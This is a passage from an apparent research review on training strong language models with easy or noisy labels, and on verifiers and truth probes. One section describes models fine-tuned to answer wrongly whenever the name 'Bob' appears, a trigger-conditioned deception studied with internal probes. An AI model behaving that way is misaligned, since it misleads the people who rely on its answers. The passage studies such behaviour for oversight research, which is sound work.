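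So few examples can't have taught the models much science or arithmetic. Across all GSM8K problems, Llama 2 70B solved 4.8% without examples and 56.2% with eight. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, largely regardless of how hard the question is. To check whether the examples merely showed the model the expected format, they also tried prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format on MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on the difficulty of the prompt's examples.

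Recovery fell when the gap in difficulty became large: on college science questions, it was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade. Hase and colleagues say they could test only on questions that people can label reliably, which excludes unsolved scientific problems. The models may also have seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

### Clean easy labels or noisy hard ones

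Hase and colleagues also asked whether a developer should prefer clean easy labels to noisy hard ones. They trained a small classifier on the internal activations of Llama 2 70B, using MMLU science questions, and assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy labels gave better accuracy on hard questions. The two-to-one ratio is only a plausible guess, based on estimates that experts answer about 90% of MMLU questions correctly but at most 72% of the difficult questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems.

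He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, reached the opposite conclusion for written solutions to math problems. They had a language model break hard problems into easier subtasks, then trained Llama 3 8B on either the full problems or the subtasks, controlling the share of wrong final answers. The model scored about 11 points higher on MATH when trained on full problems with 90% wrong answers than when trained on subtasks with 10% wrong answers.

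However, many of the wrong solutions came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the one in training, and a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. Solutions by a weaker model, Command-R, had a similar share of wrong answers but more wrong steps. When He and colleagues used them, the MATH score was 12 points lower than with solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and also lower than with subtasks. The result therefore gives little reason to keep wrong one-word labels, such as "sound" and "flawed", which contain no correct steps to learn from.

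### Chess puzzles and language tasks

Burns and colleagues had found weaker transfer in the chess experiment mentioned earlier, where training on easy puzzles raised average accuracy but not accuracy on puzzles rated 2000 or more. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on the correct first move of each puzzle. They varied the rating limit for "easy" from 800 to 1300, and each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except the one with the lowest limit, which had 25,000.

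The trained models also improved on puzzles above their training range, often up to ratings of 1500 or higher. The untrained models were hard to outperform on the hardest puzzles because their pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or above. Training on easy puzzles appears to have shifted the trained models towards the kind of move that solves easy puzzles.

In their experiment on language tasks, training on harder examples generally raised accuracy. The test questions covered every difficulty, so the result shows that easy training data are worse overall, but not how much worse they are on hard questions.

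A third, preliminary experiment looked much more favourable. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions by difficulty, turned the comparisons into ratings and trained models on the 30% or 50% of questions rated easiest. These models did very well on the hard questions. But the ratings agreed poorly with other measures of difficulty on some language tasks, partly because GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder. Burns and colleagues warn that noise in the ratings may make transfer look better than it is. If the ratings are partly random, the "easy" set contains some hard questions and the "hard" set some easy ones, so the model doesn't have to generalize as far.

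### Ten levels of difficulty

To avoid this problem, Kordi and colleagues used the model-based difficulty ratings described earlier. They trained a model on one of a benchmark's ten bins and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin of six benchmarks, with each of seven models ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. All seven were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow requests.

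The gains were mostly in bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen2.5 14B improved on easy questions after training on the easiest bin, but the benefit quickly faded in the harder half of the benchmark. As the difficulty gap between training and test questions widened, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. Training on hard questions also transferred poorly to easy ones. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions.

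The pattern varied by model and dataset. On GSM8K, Qwen models transferred moderately well between bins, but Llama models showed no transfer for most bins. On ARC, training hardly changed accuracy in any bin.

Training can push a model's score below that of the untrained model for reasons other than the gap in difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues first trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model got significantly worse. They replaced these solutions with correct ones written by language models, which suggests that the style of the originals caused the drop. Unsuitable training answers could have lowered scores on other benchmarks too, but they wouldn't by themselves explain why transfer weakened as the gap grew. Wrong gold labels are an unlikely explanation, because Kordi and colleagues found only five mislabeled questions in the hardest bin of GSM8K, less than 4% of the bin.

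### Hard for people and hard for models

Human measures of difficulty match these model-based ratings only weakly, and the strength of the match varies between benchmarks. The highest correlations that Kordi and colleagues found were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. In MATH, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08. A third-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving fell into the hardest bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A college question about classifying an enzyme fell into the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro.

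School grades and question length are only rough guides to what people find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had better data, because they used exam questions with difficulty ratings from real students. They compared these with the results of 21 language models:

| Exam | Rank correlation | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for students: share that most models failed |
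|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

Many of the questions that were hardest for students were easy for models, but most models failed almost none of the questions that students found easy. The correlation for the medical exam is low partly because nearly all models solved three quarters of its questions, which left little variation to correlate.

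A capable relabeling model may correctly label many examples that people find hard, which helps a developer with easy gold labels. But if the weak supervisor resembles these models, the gold set will contain few of the supervisor's errors. The developer also can't rely on a model to identify the examples it will get wrong. When Li and colleagues had the models rate the questions' difficulty, the ratings predicted each model's own errors barely better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.56.

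A similar mismatch appears when people and models grade work instead of answering questions. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 language models on 1,600 news summaries, each rated on four qualities. It fitted an extended Rasch model to the ratings and called a case hard if the ratings were far from the Rasch model's predictions. The rank correlation between humans and language models was 0.37 for estimates of a summary's overall quality, but only 0.09 for the hardness of individual cases. With only expert raters and larger language models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

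Models had more trouble than people judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, and less trouble judging whether it was coherent. The hardness estimates come from few human ratings per case, so noise probably lowers the correlation. But *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic short-answer scoring, similarly found that agreement between human raters on an item did not reliably predict how well language models scored it.

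### Why the results differ

The three main studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Hase and colleagues | Burns and colleagues, chess | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Mostly human | Human puzzle ratings | Results of thousands of models |
| Easy and hard groups | Two, sometimes with a middle group left out | Up to 800–1300, and 2000 or more | Ten bins |
| Training examples | Mostly 8 to 160 | 25,000 to 50,000 | About 76 to 1,200 per bin |
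| Starting model | Mostly without instruction tuning | Pretrained on strong players' games | Instruction-tuned |

Kordi and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work mainly to how difficulty is measured and how many bins are used. If human ratings are only weakly related to what is hard for a model, a training set that humans rate as easy already contains many examples that are hard for the model. Using two broad groups also means that the comparison includes questions just below and just above the dividing line, while ten bins allow a comparison of the easiest tenth with the hardest.

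Their measure better isolates the effect of difficulty for models, but it may not suit a developer whose gold set consists of whatever people could check. That set is easy for people, as in the experiments of Hase and colleagues, but may include examples that are hard for models. The results of Hase and colleagues apply more directly here, if the hard examples in the pool are no further from the gold set than college questions are from high-school ones.

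The choice of baseline also matters. Hase and colleagues divide the gain from easy examples by the gain from hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues report the gain itself. Llama 2 70B scored 85.9% on ARC without examples and 91.8% with ten randomly chosen ones, so even recovering the full gain adds only about six points. An instruction-tuned model may already have most of those points before further training, in which case Kordi and colleagues would find no gain on ARC from easy or hard questions, which is roughly what they found. The two ARC results are therefore compatible. Easy training data were about as useful as hard data in both studies, although neither was useful in Kordi and colleagues' study.

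More recent experiments suggest that the amount of data also matters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, generated arithmetic word problems and set their difficulty by the number of operations. They first trained a model on problems with 2 to 8 operations, then trained it further on 5,000 or 10,000 problems of a single difficulty. Further training on relatively easy problems improved accuracy on easy test problems but reduced it on harder ones. Further training on too few very hard problems made the model worse at every difficulty. The best training difficulty rose with the amount of data and the strength of the starting model.

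This supports Kordi and colleagues' finding of harm on harder questions, with a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on model ratings. It may also help explain why training on 50,000 easy chess puzzles didn't improve performance on hard ones, while training on a handful of easy science questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones. But it doesn't explain the disagreement between Hase and Kordi, since Kordi and colleagues' bins for ARC and GSM8K had only 117 to 132 questions each.

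The training method may account for some of it. Kordi and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods by training Qwen models on 802 planning tasks of limited complexity. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved results on more complex tasks. The best was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it finds itself.

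Reinforcement learning also did well in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026). Yadav, Yadav and Goyal trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on either the three easier levels of MATH or all five. After training on the easier levels, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.0% of level-4 problems and 14.9% of level-5 problems, compared with 24.9% and 12.5% after training on all five. Training on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easy set, led to even lower scores. They think small models rarely find a correct solution to the hardest problems and so learn little from trying. They expect the result to reverse in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

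Plain fine-tuning on easy problems sometimes works, though. *LPDS* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on variants of math problems that kept the logic but changed the difficulty. The model scored 72.9% on the full test set after training on the easiest variants, 81.1% after the middle ones and 83.0% after the hardest, all higher than the original model's score. The hard problems had the same logical structure as the easy ones, so this kind of transfer is easier than going from a short calculation to an olympiad proof.

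Most of these benchmarks may also be easier than real use. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard test sets often lack prominent features that a model could mistake for correctness, such as a remark in the prompt that someone agrees with the answer.

### When relabeling improves the labels

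For a relabeling model, its error rate on hard examples matters more than how it compares with a model trained on hard data. If the weak labels in some group of examples are wrong with probability e and the relabeling model is wrong with probability r, replacing all the weak labels changes the group's error rate from e to r. Relabeling therefore helps that group only if

r < e.

This can hold for easy examples and fail for hard ones. Suppose the pool is half easy and half hard:

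| | Weak labels wrong (e) | Relabeling model wrong (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 10% | 4% |
| Hard half | 30% | 38% |
| Whole pool | 20% | 21% |

On an easy gold set, the relabeling model would appear to remove six in ten errors. Across the whole pool, it slightly increases the number of errors and shifts more of them to the hard half. Relabeling only the easy half would lower the overall error rate to 17% but leave the hard labels unchanged.

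A developer could look only at the examples where the model disagrees with the weak label. With two possible labels, one of them must be right, so changing the label helps if the model is right in more than half of these disagreements. Suppose they disagree on 8 of every 100 easy solutions, and the model is right on 7 of those. On hard solutions, they disagree on 40 of every 100, and the model is right on 16. Both cases fit the error rates in the table. The model is right in 88% of the disagreements on easy solutions but only 40% on hard ones, so a developer who trusted it on hard solutions because of its record on easy ones would add errors. With more than two possible answers, both the model and the weak label can be wrong, and then changing the label doesn't affect the error rate.

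High recovery doesn't guarantee that r is below e. Suppose a strong model gets 40% of hard examples right without training and 60% after training on true hard labels. If easy training recovers 80% of that gain, the model is right 56% of the time and wrong 44% of the time. If only 35% of the original labels were wrong, relabeling with this model would make them worse. Another model might start at 75% and gain nothing from easy training, but it would improve the same labels because it is wrong only 25% of the time.

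When the weak labels are very poor, even an inaccurate relabeling model can help. In the Math-MC experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, described earlier, only 33% of the weak model's labels for hard questions were right, so a relabeling model that got 40% right would have helped. An untrained model with 7 billion parameters would not have helped, since it got only 27% right.

The developer might train the strong model on the easy gold labels and then use it to relabel the hard examples. If it gets most of them right, the developer can use it as it is and has less need for a corrected pool. If it gets many of them wrong, it will also write many wrong labels, though the weak labels could help because the supervisor may be right on some hard examples that the strong model gets wrong. But choosing between the two labels requires knowing how often the supervisor errs on hard examples, and the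 easy gold set doesn't contain that information.

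## Verifiers and truth probes trained on easy examples

A *verifier* only has to judge an existing answer, whereas the relabeling models in the previous section mostly had to produce answers. In the mathematicians' case, the verifier's output, "sound" or "flawed", can replace the weak label directly. For free-form answers, the developer can have a solver write many solutions and use the one that the verifier rates highest.

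A *truth probe* serves the same purpose using a language model's internal activations. It works like the probes that filter weak labels, but it scores how likely a statement is to be true, and this score becomes the new label.

### Why judging might transfer better

People can often check an answer they could not have found. For example, they can confirm a root of an equation just by substituting it. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) describes a problem as a set of constraints. A model that writes an answer from scratch tends to overlook the less obvious constraints, but checking a candidate answer against the problem reveals which constraints that answer violates.

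Long solutions also consist of short steps, and many steps in hard solutions resemble those in easy ones. A verifier that has learned to spot a division by zero in school algebra may spot it in an olympiad proof too. Unlike a verifier, a solver also has to know which steps to take. Sun and colleagues found that even verifiers trained only on whether the final answer was right had partly learned to judge steps. Their predictions agreed more with a step-trained verifier's predictions than with the correctness of the final answers.

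However, length makes checking less reliable even if no single step gets harder. A verifier accepts a sound solution only if it passes every step. If it passes each sound step with probability 0.98, independently, it accepts 90% of sound five-step solutions but only 67% of sound twenty-step ones.

A verifier trained on easy examples could lose as much accuracy on hard ones as a solver does, even if checking is easier than solving at every level of difficulty.

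### Reward models trained on the easier levels of MATH

Sun and colleagues tested the idea in 2024. They treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy, and for levels 4 and 5 they supplied only the questions. They trained solvers and *reward models*, which are verifiers that output a numerical score, on the easy levels. All the models were versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics, with 7 or 34 billion parameters.

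They used the reward models for *weighted voting*, which adds up the scores of the sampled solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. One level-5 problem asked for the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds, given that it travels a kilometre in 2.5 hours. The correct answer is 10 metres, but 139 solutions gave 36 metres and only 99 gave 10. The total score was 11.3 for the wrong answer and 23.7 for the right one, so weighted voting picked the right one. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter models reached 52.5% on 500 test problems of all levels. An ordinary majority vote over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%. The advantage of weighted voting was larger on the hard levels.

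Ranking solutions is easier for a verifier than relabeling them. In the robot example, solutions with the right answer scored 0.24 on average, and those with the wrong one scored 0.08. That gap was enough for the right answer to win the vote, but a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected more than half of the solutions with the right answer.

A programming experiment gives a better idea of how much the verifier lost on hard problems. Sun and colleagues trained a solver and a verifier, both with 34 billion parameters, on introductory problems only. The verifier then picked one of 16 programs for each test problem:

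| Test problems | Solved by a random program | Solved by the verifier's choice | Solved by at least one of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Interview | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| Competition | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

The verifier achieved 44% of the possible improvement on introductory problems and 42% on the harder interview problems, so it seems to have transferred well. On competition problems it achieved only a sixth, but there were just 100 of them.

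Sun and colleagues also used the reward models to train solvers by reinforcement learning. The results for the 7-billion-parameter solver were:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on easy solutions | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| Reinforcement, easy problems with true answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
| Reinforcement, all problems with true answers | 42.0% | 10.7% | 25.6% |
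| Reinforcement, all problems, hard ones scored only by the verifier | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |

The last solver did best on both groups and beat the one trained with true answers to the hard problems. But the test set has only about 260 hard problems, and the last solver got just two more of them right than the solver trained on easy problems alone. On a different training set, the same method reached 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier reinforcement-learning result, which used all levels.

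Another reinforcement-learning algorithm, iterative DPO, gave the opposite result. On that second training set, a solver trained on easy problems solved 16.0% of the hard test problems, but only 10.7% when Sun and colleagues added hard training problems scored by the verifier. The verifier may not be the only cause of the drop, since using true answers for the hard problems also lowered accuracy, to 12.2%.

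These experiments also do not establish that verifiers transfer better than solvers. With supervised training alone, the 7-billion-parameter solver trained on easy solutions solved 12.2% of the hard problems, compared with 9.9% for one trained on all levels, so there was no easy-to-hard gap for a verifier to close.

### Finding errors in olympiad solutions

Sun and colleagues judged their verifiers mainly by how much the verifiers helped solvers. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured verification directly. Experts examined 3,400 solutions by twelve open models and marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school), MATH (competition) and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A verifier's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy at finding the first wrong step in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting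 solutions with no wrong step.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The first three are specialised error detectors, and the last two are general language models prompted to check the solution. The detector trained on PRM800K is closest to the developer's situation, because that dataset contains human step labels on MATH problems. It accepted 95% of sound solutions on GSM8K and 86% on Omni-MATH, but the share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error fell from 53% to 30%.

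Zhou and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Language models that write out their reasoning rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder. One possible reason for the difference is that a detector scores each step without solving the problem, so it has no wrong answer of its own to compare with the solution.

Zheng and colleagues set the Skywork detector's cut-off on GSM8K, as a developer with only easy gold labels would have to. Choosing the best cut-off for each dataset raised its score only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. The main problem was therefore that the detector barely separated right steps from wrong ones on hard problems, which recalibration can't fix.

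The datasets differ in solution length and label certainty as well as difficulty. The benchmark's flawed solutions averaged 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, so a verifier has more steps to check in the harder set. The Omni-MATH labels are also less certain, since the first three experts agreed on only 48% of its flawed solutions, compared with 67% for GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because experts could not agree, so the remaining ones may be easier to judge than typical olympiad solutions.

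Some detectors also learned from labels that are unreliable on hard problems. Math-Shepherd was trained to treat a step as correct if solutions continuing from it often reach the right final answer. On GSM8K, 3.5% of solutions with the right final answer contained a flawed step, compared with 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A detector can thus learn from easy examples that a right answer implies sound reasoning, but this holds for only about half of the right answers on Omni-MATH. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found a very low ProcessBench score for a detector trained on automatically generated labels, and the best score for one trained with large-scale step supervision.

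The reasoning model o1-mini scored only 11 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, so a verifier can remain accurate on olympiad problems. But o1-mini is a general model, not a detector fitted to easy gold labels, so its score is weak evidence about how well such detectors transfer to hard problems.

### Solutions by stronger models

The next benchmark, Hard2Verify, was much harder. Pandit and colleagues had experts label 200 olympiad-level solutions written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three frontier models of 2025. The table gives the F1 score for finding the first error and the *balanced accuracy* on whole solutions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on sound and flawed solutions, so guessing gives 50%.

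| Verifier | First error, F1 | Whole solution, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 57.0% |

The Qwen detector had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and Llama 58.0. The weaker verifiers failed because they marked nearly every step as correct. Scores fell partly because the problems were harder, but also because the solutions came from much stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to spot, and because most problems asked for a proof or another open-ended response. The experts also counted a step as wrong if it wasn't sufficiently justified, whereas many detectors learn to judge only whether a step could lead to the right answer.

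The step-level F1 of gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9 when the model reasoned at length. Majority votes over up to 16 brief judgments hardly improved on a single brief judgment.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, when they tested six models on human-graded proofs of olympiad-level problems. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs an average of 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, but the two groups' rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Verifiers sometimes repeated a flawed argument and approved it, and sometimes supplied a missing justification themselves without reporting the gap.

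Different prompts removed much of this weakness. Naik and colleagues used eight prompts, each describing a different way to look for errors, to collect twelve judgments of each proof. They accepted a proof if at least eight of the twelve were favourable. On one dataset this raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%, so the small model evidently had more ability to check proofs than a single prompt revealed. But they chose the prompts and the voting rule using several hundred graded examples, and a developer with gold labels only for easy problems has no comparable set of graded olympiad proofs.

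### Probes on models trained to answer wrongly

A language model may encode the right answer internally even when its output is wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe fitted on easy examples could recover the right answer on hard ones. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for instance, the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

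Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They counted the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. For addition, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number. They scored recovery by AUC. The floor was the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling was the score of one trained on true labels in Alice's contexts.

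The best probe used the activations for both possible answers to each question. Its AUC of 0.79 recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. When only the name changed and the questions did not get harder, the best recovery was 89%. Changing the name therefore lowered recovery by about 11 points, and the increase in difficulty lowered it by roughly another 14.

Recovery on individual datasets often differed greatly from the average. It was 92% for judging whether a review was positive, 49% for subtraction and 40% for school science questions. For two datasets, the figure was meaningless because the floor and ceiling were almost equal.

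The probe's layer also mattered. On Alice's easy questions, the truth and the model's answer coincide, so a probe can learn to predict either. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth in Bob's contexts, while some on later layers reproduced Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe came close to the best performance on the training distribution. A developer could apply the same rule without labels for hard examples.

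Probes trained without labels did worse. They look for a direction on which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. One such method, CCS, recovered 54% when fitted on Alice's easy questions and 15% when fitted on questions of every difficulty and from both contexts, so more representative data did not compensate for the missing labels.

These results probably come from a favourable case, because fine-tuning had taught the models the right answers from true labels, seemingly for hard questions as well as easy ones. In practice, a developer would have no true labels for the hard questions, and the model might not know the answers.

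### Features more noticeable than truth

A probe can also fail on questions that are not especially hard if it learns to detect something other than truth. Canavan and colleagues trained a linear probe on simple statements that one number is larger than another. They used it, along with several prompting methods and unsupervised probes, to decide which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct.

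In one version of the test, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. The mathematics was identical in every version, so difficulty can't explain the drop. A probe trained only on number comparisons sees no examples that would teach it to ignore a professor's answer.

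The conflict was clearer on a collection of political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the probe's labels matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The same was true of every other method except one type of ensemble.

The probe transferred surprisingly well to a different task, recognising malicious sequences of computer commands. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked malicious sequences above safe ones with an AUC of 0.87, although it was trained only on number comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on the same commands was 0.67, so the difference comes from the model.

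Canavan and colleagues also mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The opinions have no correct label, so a good probe should give them middling scores. They measured the share of the variation in all scores that came from differences among the GSM8K solutions. This share is 50% if scores for opinions and solutions have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the opinions all get similar, middling scores. It was below 60% for every method that used no labels from the target task, including some that separated right from wrong solutions with an AUC above 0.8.

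This overconfidence arose because the easy training set contained no questions without a definite answer. It does not reflect a lack of ability, since the opinion questions have no correct answer. A probe trained on the actual mixture, with a target of 0.5 for opinions, handled them well. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and some methods only learned to tell the two datasets apart. But a real pool could also contain ambiguous problems, and a developer who trusted only confident verdicts would then accept meaningless labels for some of them.

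### When checking requires solving

Pandit and colleagues offer some evidence that checking is easier than solving. They had each of the three frontier models check its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

However, this is a low bar. If a verifier called every step correct, the share of steps it judged correctly would equal the share that were written correctly. To do better, a verifier only has to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones.

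Other results suggest that a verifier needs some ability to solve the problem. Pandit and colleagues observed that their verifiers ranked roughly in order of the models' ability to solve very hard problems. The human annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and only had to find errors, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

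In the extreme case, a verifier solves the problem itself and compares answers, as many of the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues studied tended to do. Suppose such a verifier solves 30% of hard problems, and its wrong answers rarely match other wrong answers. It rejects nearly all incorrect solutions, but also 70% of the correct ones. It relabels no better than a solver, and all the limits on easy-to-hard transfer in solvers apply to it.

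Checking an answer requires more solving for some problems than for others. Substituting a proposed root into an equation takes almost no work. But often the only way to check a claim that there are 1,260 ways to seat some guests is to count them again. This may be why Sun and colleagues' reward models transferred best on algebra and precalculus and worst on counting and probability, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

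Proofs fall somewhere in between. A reader can check a fully detailed proof without being able to come up with it, but proofs in ordinary language leave gaps, and the reader may have to fill a gap to decide whether it is harmless. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by rewriting a proof as separate modules and checking each one. On Hard2Verify, the method found every error in about as many proofs as an ordinary verifier did, and it did better on a set of research papers.

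Naik and colleagues' results are the best evidence that verifying requires less ability than solving, since their smallest models came within about 11 points of the best one. But guessing gives 50%, so the weakest model achieved about 70% of the best model's advantage over chance. The proofs were also only at competition level. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examined 21 research-level proofs and concluded that models readily accept false proofs written in formal-sounding language in unfamiliar areas of mathematics. The sample is small, but research-level proofs are among the hardest to get gold labels for.

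A developer might ask the models themselves which answers a verifier can reliably check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested something similar with the rules of an automated credit agent, some of which require judgment. Every model was too ready to call the rules that require judgment checkable. The models agreed on the obvious cases and made the same mistakes on the others, so asking several of them would not have helped much. Only 24 rules required judgment, so the size of the bias is uncertain, but its direction was the same for every model.

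## What a strong model learns from wrongly corrected hard labels

Noise matrices, relabeling models and verifiers all leave some labels on hard examples wrong. A strong model trained on those labels doesn't necessarily repeat their errors, and two sets of labels with the same share of errors can produce very different models.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 flawed hard solutions, 300 of them wrongly labelled "sound". If these errors are random, nothing about a solution reveals whether its label is wrong. The strong model then does best by treating similar solutions alike, and because 70% of the labels are right, it classifies all 1,000 as flawed. The errors average out as long as the model doesn't memorise individual labels.

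Suppose the 300 wrong labels all belong to solutions that use generating functions, a technique the supervisor doesn't understand. The strong model can easily recognise generating functions, and it fits the labels perfectly by calling these solutions sound and the others flawed. Training therefore pushes it towards that rule, and it ends up wrong on all 300. The miss rate is 30% in both cases, so a noise matrix doesn't show the difference.

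Random errors average out only when most similar examples have the right label. If the supervisor randomly misses 70% of the flaws in hard solutions, as in the earlier worked example, the strong model learns to call all of those solutions sound.

A correction can do harm by turning random errors into systematic ones. A relabeling model tends to give similar solutions the same label, so its mistakes are often consistent. Suppose it replaces the 300 random errors with 200 errors, all on solutions that use generating functions. The labels are now more accurate, but a strong model trained on them could get 200 solutions wrong instead of none. This may be one reason why CANOLA, as described earlier, lowered the share of wrong labels on a set of medical scans but led to a worse classifier.

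### Equally accurate labels, different students

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error patterns. They first built a case in which the student could copy its supervisor exactly. Both were linear classifiers that answered science questions from a language model's internal activations, but the supervisor had access to only some of them. The student barely improved on the supervisor. It also agreed with the supervisor's labels more often than those labels were correct, so it had learned some of the errors.

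When they instead flipped true labels at random until the accuracy was the same, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of a supervisor's labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

They then made six sets of weak labels for each of several language tasks. One came from an actual weak model. For the other five, they started with true labels and flipped as many as the weak model had got wrong, choosing:

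- random examples
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the examples that this strong model got right most confidently

All six sets had the same accuracy, but the performance gap recovered varied widely between them. Students trained on the weak model's own errors often improved at first and then began to copy the errors. Students trained with errors on the longest examples began copying much sooner, while those trained with random errors often kept improving throughout. The "longest" set is probably the closest to the mathematicians' case, because hard solutions tend to be long and length is easy to detect.

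In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues put the weak label in the prompt by adding a sentence in which a speaker calls the answer correct or incorrect and asks for the model's opinion. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. They also tried a *confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own predictions rather than entirely on the weak labels. This loss had raised recovery to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but with the label in the prompt, recovery was only 0.046.

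Few real datasets make copying this easy. In the main experiments, larger students copied the weak model's errors less than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at imitating their human supervisors. If they are, the results could be closer to those of the extreme test.

These experiments show that an accurate noise rate can still misrepresent the noise. A developer who measured an 18% noise rate and then tested a training method on labels with 18% random errors would probably be too optimistic about how well the method would work on the real labels. He et al. found a similar problem with written solutions. Among training sets with the same share of wrong final answers, differences in the share of wrong steps could change a student model's MATH accuracy by up to 30 points.

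Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the point exact for a simple type of student, a linear model trained with squared error. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it isn't. The student inherits the first part and filters out the second, so

student's error = A + size of the inherited part,

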